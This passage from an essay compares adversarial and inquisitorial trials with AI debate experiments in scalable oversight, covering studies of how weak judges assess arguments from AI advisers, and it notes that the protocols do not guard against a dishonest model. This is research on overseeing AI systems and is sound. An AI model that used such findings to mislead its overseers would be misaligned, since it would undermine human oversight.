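Kobayashi and Froeb, unlike Shin, found that neither procedure is always better. The earlier example with five engineers showed how one extreme estimate can mislead an adversarial court, which hears only the lowest and highest estimates. An inquisitorial court would average all the estimates instead. But hearing only the extremes can be more accurate than averaging, depending on how the estimates vary.

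Suppose *n* engineers make independent estimates that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with the truth at the midpoint. The variance, which is the average squared error, is

- for the average of all the estimates, 1 / (12*n*)
- for the midpoint between the lowest and highest, 1 / (2(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2))

With ten engineers, the midpoint has the smaller variance. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same overall spread, the result reverses:

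| How the ten estimates vary | Variance of the midpoint between extremes | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.0038 | 0.0083 |
| Bell curve with the same spread | 0.0155 | 0.0083 |

When the estimates have fixed limits, the lowest and highest of ten will usually be close to those limits, so their midpoint is close to the truth. Estimates that follow a bell curve have no fixed limits, and one unusually high or low estimate can move the midpoint a long way.

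These figures illustrate the trade-off and do not come from Kobayashi and Froeb's paper. Each court is given the same ten estimates, although the parties' main advantage in the model is that they are better informed. Extra searching would help much more when estimates are evenly spread than when they follow a bell curve. With evenly spread estimates, the midpoint of ten is as accurate as an average of 22. With a bell curve, the parties would need more than 50 estimates between them to match an average of ten.

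The results of other economic models also depend on their assumptions. Emons and Fluet (2009) let parties distort evidence at a cost and find that either procedure can be better, depending on the conditions. In Kim's model of expert testimony, decisions are less accurate under a decentralized arrangement than under a centralized one because of how the litigants behave. *Adversarial Decision Making* finds that the adversarial bias towards extreme interpretations disappears as the amount of evidence grows.

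Money can matter as much as accuracy when choosing between the two procedures. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But inquisitorial procedure may still be better overall, because the state can control all spending on investigation. Under adversarial procedure, spending depends mainly on what individuals can afford, so a driver with little money may get too little investigation.

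Settling the legal dispute requires evidence about real courts. These models show what that evidence would have to cover, including how much each party knows, what the factfinder infers from silence, and who pays for the search.

### Advisers who can change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers were free to agree. They gave difficult multiple-choice questions to pairs of AI models and kept 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer for up to five turns. In the collaborative version, each model read the other's argument, looked for the main point of disagreement, and then kept its answer or adopted the other one. The models stopped when they agreed, and a weaker model gave the final answer.

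| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, model pair and question set. Debate did particularly badly. Since one of the models' two answers was always right, a judge could have reached 50% by tossing a coin. Collaboration's advantage averaged 21.3 percentage points with one pair of models but only 4.3 with the other.

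Jiang and colleagues explain the result with a formula that, slightly simplified, is

*A* ≈ *T* + *Dq*

The judge's accuracy depends on how often the models agree on the right answer, how often they still disagree, and how often the judge chooses correctly when they disagree. In debate the models always disagree, so accuracy depends entirely on the judge's choices, and a very weak judge is right little more than 50% of the time. In the collaborative version the models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, so accuracy depended almost entirely on how often they agreed on the right answer. One of the judges accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Collaboration therefore helps when the models are more likely to agree on the right answer than the judge is to recognise it after a debate.

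To test this, the researchers used one pair of models and varied the judge's ability. The weakest judges were on average 6.3 percentage points more accurate with collaboration than with debate, but two stronger groups were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges could follow the arguments and learn from the conflict. The other pair of models couldn't be used to repeat the test because its judges differed too little in ability.

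The experiment suggests an alternative to opposing experts in court. Two neutral engineers could discuss why their estimates of the car's speed differed and then give the jury a joint report. This might help most with technical evidence that the jury would struggle to assess. If people respond as these models did, a court with a more capable factfinder might prefer to hear the engineers argue.

Two engineers working for opposite sides are different because each may have a reason not to give way. Jiang and colleagues assumed that their models were generally honest, and they warn that neither protocol protects the judge against a fundamentally dishonest one. Even honest advisers can agree on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap". Their collaborative judges were less accurate on average than the better model of each pair was alone (62.1% against 64.6%), so some discussions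 must have led that model to abandon a correct answer. A jury that saw only the final report would not know that the engineers had once disagreed.

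## From experimental accuracy to trial verdicts

Researchers have no answer key for real trials, so Damaska thought they could hardly study how accurate the verdicts are. Legal scholars instead measure accuracy indirectly. Some compare a jury's verdict with the opinion of the judge at the same trial, and others count convictions that later proved mistaken.

### Asking the judge who watched the trial

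In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided cases that were tried before juries. *The American Jury* (1966) reports answers from 555 judges about 3,576 trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with just over 300 trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. The judges recorded their verdicts before they heard the jury's.

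Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the older trials and 75% of the newer ones. Both figures count hung juries, which could not reach a verdict, as half convictions and half acquittals. In most of the disagreements, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted. This happened in 19% of the newer trials, and the reverse happened in 6%.

A judge and jury can agree and both be wrong, as they would if they both believed a shopkeeper who was honestly mistaken. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Eisenberg and colleagues found that juries generally needed stronger evidence than judges did to convict, so a judge and a jury who both thought the driver was probably guilty could still reach opposite verdicts. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) describes another explanation, Kalven and Zeisel's view that jurors feel free to act on values outside the law when the evidence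 is close. An acquittal might then express sympathy for the driver without showing what the jurors thought about the light.

The judges also gave only hypothetical verdicts, whereas the juries' could send defendants to prison. The overall figure combines places with very different rates of agreement, from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix.

### From agreement to accuracy

Even so, the rate of agreement limits how accurate juries can be. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, works out the limit. In the simplest case, the judge and the jury are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

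*R* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

With hung juries left out, *R* was 77% in the newer trials, which makes *p* about 87%. In the older trials *R* was 80%, which makes *p* about 89%. Spencer uses the higher of the equation's two solutions. The lower one, 13% for the newer trials, exists because two factfinders who are usually wrong will also usually agree.

He treats these figures as a likely upper limit on jury accuracy, on two assumptions. The first is that judges are on average at least as accurate as juries. If judges were ten percentage points better, the estimate for juries in the newer trials would fall to 82%. The second is that the mistakes of judges and juries are either unrelated or tend to occur in the same cases. They hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar will often fool both, which raises agreement without raising accuracy.

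The estimate is no help in choosing between adversarial and inquisitorial procedure, because the judge and the jury both watched the same adversarial trial. Nobody knows what those judges would have concluded if they had read a dossier and questioned the witnesses themselves.

### Counting wrongful convictions

Samuel Gross, who had earlier disputed Langbein's praise of German courts, tried a different approach with three co-authors in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien et al., 2014). They studied death sentences because American courts and lawyers re-examine them far more thoroughly than other convictions. Death sentences are fewer than one in a thousand prison sentences, yet they accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012.

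Of the 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, 117 (1.6%) had been exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004. This figure understates the rate of wrongful convictions, since many of the others had only recently arrived on death row, and many more had moved to life sentences, after which their cases received much less attention. Prisoners no longer under threat of execution were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate of those who were.

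The researchers therefore used survival analysis, a method from medicine for studies that some patients leave early. At each point after conviction, they divided the number of new exonerations by the number of prisoners still under threat, then combined these rates over time. They estimated that if everyone had remained under threat, 4.1% would have been exonerated within about 21 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

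The method assumes that prisoners who left death row would have had the same chance of exoneration as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues doubt this, because officials with worries about a prisoner's guilt may reduce the sentence. If the prisoners who received lesser sentences had twice the average chance of exoneration and those who were executed had none, the estimate would be 4.4%. The method also treats exoneration as a sign of innocence. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would be 3.7%, but the researchers think it more likely that they missed innocent people who were never cleared.

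They warn against applying the figure to other crimes. It also leaves out guilty people whom juries acquitted, and there is no comparable figure for an inquisitorial system.

Registers of exonerations exist for both kinds of system. Toglia, Helm and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, examined those of the United States, England and Wales, and the Netherlands, where judges rely on a dossier and there is no jury. False confessions, mistaken eyewitnesses and official misconduct recur across the registers. But Toglia and colleagues caution that a register does not measure how common wrongful convictions are. It records only the mistakes that someone found and a court accepted, so a country with a short list may make few mistakes or may seldom look for them. American appeal courts mostly check whether the trial followed the rules, and they had given some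 form of relief to only 14% of the first 200 people later cleared by DNA. England and Wales has a commission that can send doubtful convictions back to the appeal courts.

### What 84% accuracy could mean in a criminal court

These difficulties are a reason not to apply the experimental figures directly to courts, but the figures can be used in an illustration. Judges in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in the consultancies. In the illustration, two criminal courts have those levels of accuracy. Each tries 1,000 defendants, of whom 100 are innocent, and each is equally accurate with guilty and innocent defendants.

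| | Court with 84% accuracy | Court with 74% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants convicted | 756 | 666 |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 16 | 26 |
| Innocent defendants acquitted | 84 | 74 |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 144 | 234 |
| Share of those convicted who are innocent | 2% | 4% |
| Share of those acquitted who are guilty | 63% | 76% |

In both courts, most of the people acquitted are guilty, although neither court is especially lenient. Guilty defendants outnumber innocent ones nine to one, so even a modest error rate among the guilty produces more wrongful acquittals than there are innocent defendants.

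If *i* is the share of defendants who are innocent and *a* is the court's accuracy, the share of convicted people who are innocent is

*W* = *i*(1 − *a*) / [*i*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *i*)*a*]

If half of the defendants were innocent, the more accurate court's figure would rise from 2% to 16%. This is also why the estimate for death sentences can't be converted into a level of accuracy. A wrongful conviction rate of 4% could come from a court that is right 74% of the time and tries few innocent people, or from one that is right 96% of the time and tries equal numbers of innocent and guilty people.

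The standard of proof in criminal courts is supposed to protect more innocent defendants, even though this means acquitting more guilty ones. In most debate experiments, wrong answers don't correspond to wrongful convictions or acquittals, so the results can't be used to measure this trade-off.

### When the less accurate factfinder may be the better one

Someone comparing the two imaginary courts would choose the one with 84% accuracy, because it convicts fewer innocent people and acquits fewer guilty ones. The choice is harder when one procedure convicts fewer innocent people than the other but acquits more guilty ones.

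Spencer found a possible example in the newer set of American trials. Using the verdicts together with the judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence, he fitted a statistical model in which the defendant's true guilt is an unobserved category. One version of the model puts the share of defendants who were not guilty at 28% and gives these estimates:

| Factfinder | Overall accuracy | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
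|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 88% | 37% | 2% |
| Jury | 83% | 25% | 14% |

In 1,000 such trials, judges would convict about 104 innocent people and acquit 14 guilty ones. Juries would convict 70 innocent people and acquit 101 guilty ones. Using juries would therefore mean 34 fewer wrongful convictions and about 87 more wrongful acquittals. Juries are the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is more than about two and a half times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

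The right weight may depend on the kind of case. Spencer cites a 1970 opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Harlan, who thought a mistaken verdict in a civil suit for money is generally no worse for one side than for the other, while convicting an innocent person is far worse than freeing a guilty one. On that view, one procedure could be better for the charge against the driver and another for a claim by the pedestrian's family, even if each procedure had the same error rates in both cases.

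The estimates are uncertain. The 12-point difference in wrongful convictions has a standard error of 10 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The model may also count some guilty people as innocent because the evidence against them was weak. But whatever the exact figures, an experiment that reports only overall accuracy gives wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals the same weight.

### When neither side is right

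In most debate experiments, exactly one of the two answers is correct. Elasky and Nakasako dropped this condition in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (2026). In one version, two AI debaters each wrote a program to solve the same problem, and each argued for its own program. A weaker model judged the programs and could accept both, one or neither.

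When both programs were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time when the models argued without replying to each other. Across all problems in this version, the judge accepted 30% of the wrong programs when it saw no arguments, 39% after separate arguments and 90% after a debate.

Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. They also found preliminary signs that their judges were inclined to accept both programs. That inclination alone can't explain the result, because the same judge rejected most of the wrong programs when it judged them without a debate.

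These are the most extreme figures in the study, and they come from small models. Both programs were correct in 82% of these contests, so only a minority had two wrong answers. Across 16 comparisons that varied the models, the tasks and the format, debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11, about equal in four and more accurate in one. In the later experiment by Elasky and colleagues, judges often accepted fewer wrong answers when stronger models were used with a single proposer and a critic. Debate can make a judge too trusting when neither debater has a reason to say that both are wrong.

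A trial can have the same problem. The prosecutor may say the driver ran a red light, and the defence may say the light was green, when in fact it was amber and the brakes failed. The law partly addresses this by letting a jury acquit without believing the defence's account. But a juror who treats the trial as a choice between two stories might convict because the defence's story is weaker. If people share the tendency these model judges showed, clearly reminding jurors that both accounts may be false could help. An official who directs the inquiry could also have the brakes examined, whereas a jury can't order new evidence.

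### Facts, intentions and legal standards

Damaska uses a charge of manslaughter by reckless driving to explain why even a complete film of the collision would not settle every question in the driver's case. The car's speed and the colour of the light are external facts, which somebody could have observed. What the driver knew or intended is an internal fact, which the court has to infer. Whether the driving fell far enough below the expected standard of care is an evaluation. The court's evaluation can be legally correct or incorrect, but it isn't true or false in the way that a statement about the car's speed is.

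The debates over QuALITY stories cover more than external facts. The question about Pashkov concerned his reasons for dealing with the Cubans, which is a fact about his state of mind, though a fictional one that readers could settle from the text. To answer "Was Pashkov reckless?", the judge would have to apply a standard that the story does not contain, and lawyers with the full text might still disagree.

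Trials also differ from debate experiments in their standard of proof. Spencer distinguishes a procedurally correct verdict, which properly applies the law to the evidence presented, from the verdict an observer with perfect information would reach. If the driver ran the light but the prosecution's only evidence is the testimony of an uncertain shopkeeper, an acquittal is procedurally correct even though the observer would convict. In a debate experiment, a judge who says the evidence does not settle the question gets no credit for it except through a calibration score.

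### The cases that never reach a trial

Experimenters choose their questions, whereas courts receive the cases that the parties have failed to resolve. More than 90% of criminal cases in the United States end in plea bargains, according to Toglia and colleagues, and 70% to 80% of defendants in England and Wales plead guilty. The remaining cases are not a random sample. Eisenberg and colleagues describe a place where juries have a reputation for acquitting. Prosecutors and defence lawyers there will consider this when deciding which cases to bargain over, so the cases that reach trial may differ from those elsewhere. Two courts could therefore have different error rates even if their factfinders were equally good.

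Changing the procedure would also change how parties bargain over settlements. A 2022 experiment by Guerra and colleagues gives some idea of how. They recruited 234 people from a pool of students in Lausanne to play doctors and patients. The doctor first decided whether to pay for extra care, which cut the chance of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. If the patient was harmed, the two went to trial over damages of 100 units, though in one version of the game they could settle first. At trial, the two sides competed by spending, and the party in the right had a head start of 20 units under the adversarial procedure and 70 under the inquisitorial one.

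| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending per party when nobody could settle | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Average spending per party after settlement talks failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Disputes settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Doctors who took care when nobody could settle | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Doctors who took care when settlement was possible | 50.2% | 56.8% |

The higher settlement rate in the adversarial version fits the researchers' theory. A trial was expected to cost the two parties together 80 units in the adversarial version and 30 in the inquisitorial one, so adversarial parties had more to gain from settling. The extra settlements did not make up for the more expensive trials. If a settled dispute counts as costing nothing, the two parties together spent an average of about 73 units per dispute in the adversarial version and 58 in the inquisitorial one.

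More doctors took care in the inquisitorial version, but the difference was not statistically significant when settlement was possible or when the analysis controlled for the price of care. Careful doctors also won more often in the inquisitorial version. The researchers built the judge's accuracy into the game by giving the larger head start to whoever was in the right, so the results are not evidence that investigating judges are accurate. They show what may happen if an active judge makes it harder to win a bad case by spending money.

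A full comparison of the two systems would therefore have to include the terms on which people settle. An innocent driver who pleads guilty to avoid a long sentence is wrongly convicted, but no measure of trial accuracy would include that conviction. As with unequal lawyers, the risk is greatest for defendants who can't afford to fight.

### Stakes and delay

In the debate experiments, nobody went to prison if the judge was wrong. The higher stakes of a trial could make jurors pay closer attention, but they also give witnesses more reason to lie. Delay can also weaken testimony. A printed story does not change during a debate, but the shopkeeper's memory of the light will fade while the lawyers prepare. A slower procedure that finds more witnesses may hear them when they remember less.

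Mistakes also take longer to correct in trials than in experiments. An experimenter can score a verdict immediately, while prisoners exonerated after a death sentence waited an average of about ten years after conviction. Two procedures with the same error rate could do very different amounts of harm if mistakes were discovered sooner under one of them.

### Defending adversarial trials without claiming accuracy

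Some of the best-known arguments for adversarial procedure, including Freedman's appeal to human dignity, would hold even if inquisitorial courts proved more accurate. Freedman describes the American adversary system as a set of rights, including the rights to have a lawyer, confront witnesses and make the government prove its case. He quotes the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who sees these rights partly as expressions of respect for the accused, whatever the verdict. On this view, a driver who ran the light is still entitled to a lawyer who fights the charge.

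Freedman contrasts this with trials in which the defence lawyer served the state. In one Bulgarian treason case, the lawyer ridiculed the client's defence, and the court convicted the client, who was executed. The authorities later found the verdict was wrong. The example supports independent defence lawyers but is a weaker argument against modern inquisitorial systems, because in Germany, for example, the defence lawyer also serves the client.

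Freedman also makes an argument about people who never stand trial. He cites Jethro Lieberman, who argues that most defendants are guilty because prosecutors who expect a fierce defence are reluctant to charge people they know to be innocent, and who considers this a strength of the system. If 300 of the 1,000 defendants in the illustration were innocent instead of 100, the court with 84% accuracy would convict 48 innocent people instead of 16. Researchers could in principle test Lieberman's claim, but not by measuring how often judges choose the right answer once a debate has begun.

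Freedman gives another example, from a community where defence lawyers kept pointing out that drug charges rested on the word of a single police officer. After four acquittals, the police began to use hidden transmitters and marked money. If those four defendants were guilty, a measure of trial accuracy would include four mistakes but would not reflect the better evidence in later cases.

People may also regard adversarial trials as fairer. *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* describes an experiment in which researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe they faced a charge of wrongdoing that they knew was false. After an adversarial or a nonadversarial trial, the students learned that they had been found innocent or guilty. They rated the adversarial procedure as fairer and its verdicts as more accurate and less biased. These ratings are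 evidence of the students' confidence in the procedure, not of its accuracy. Public acceptance of verdicts is valuable to a legal system, but less so when the verdicts are wrong.

An accuracy experiment could at most show how many extra mistakes come with these other benefits. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether the benefits justified those mistakes.
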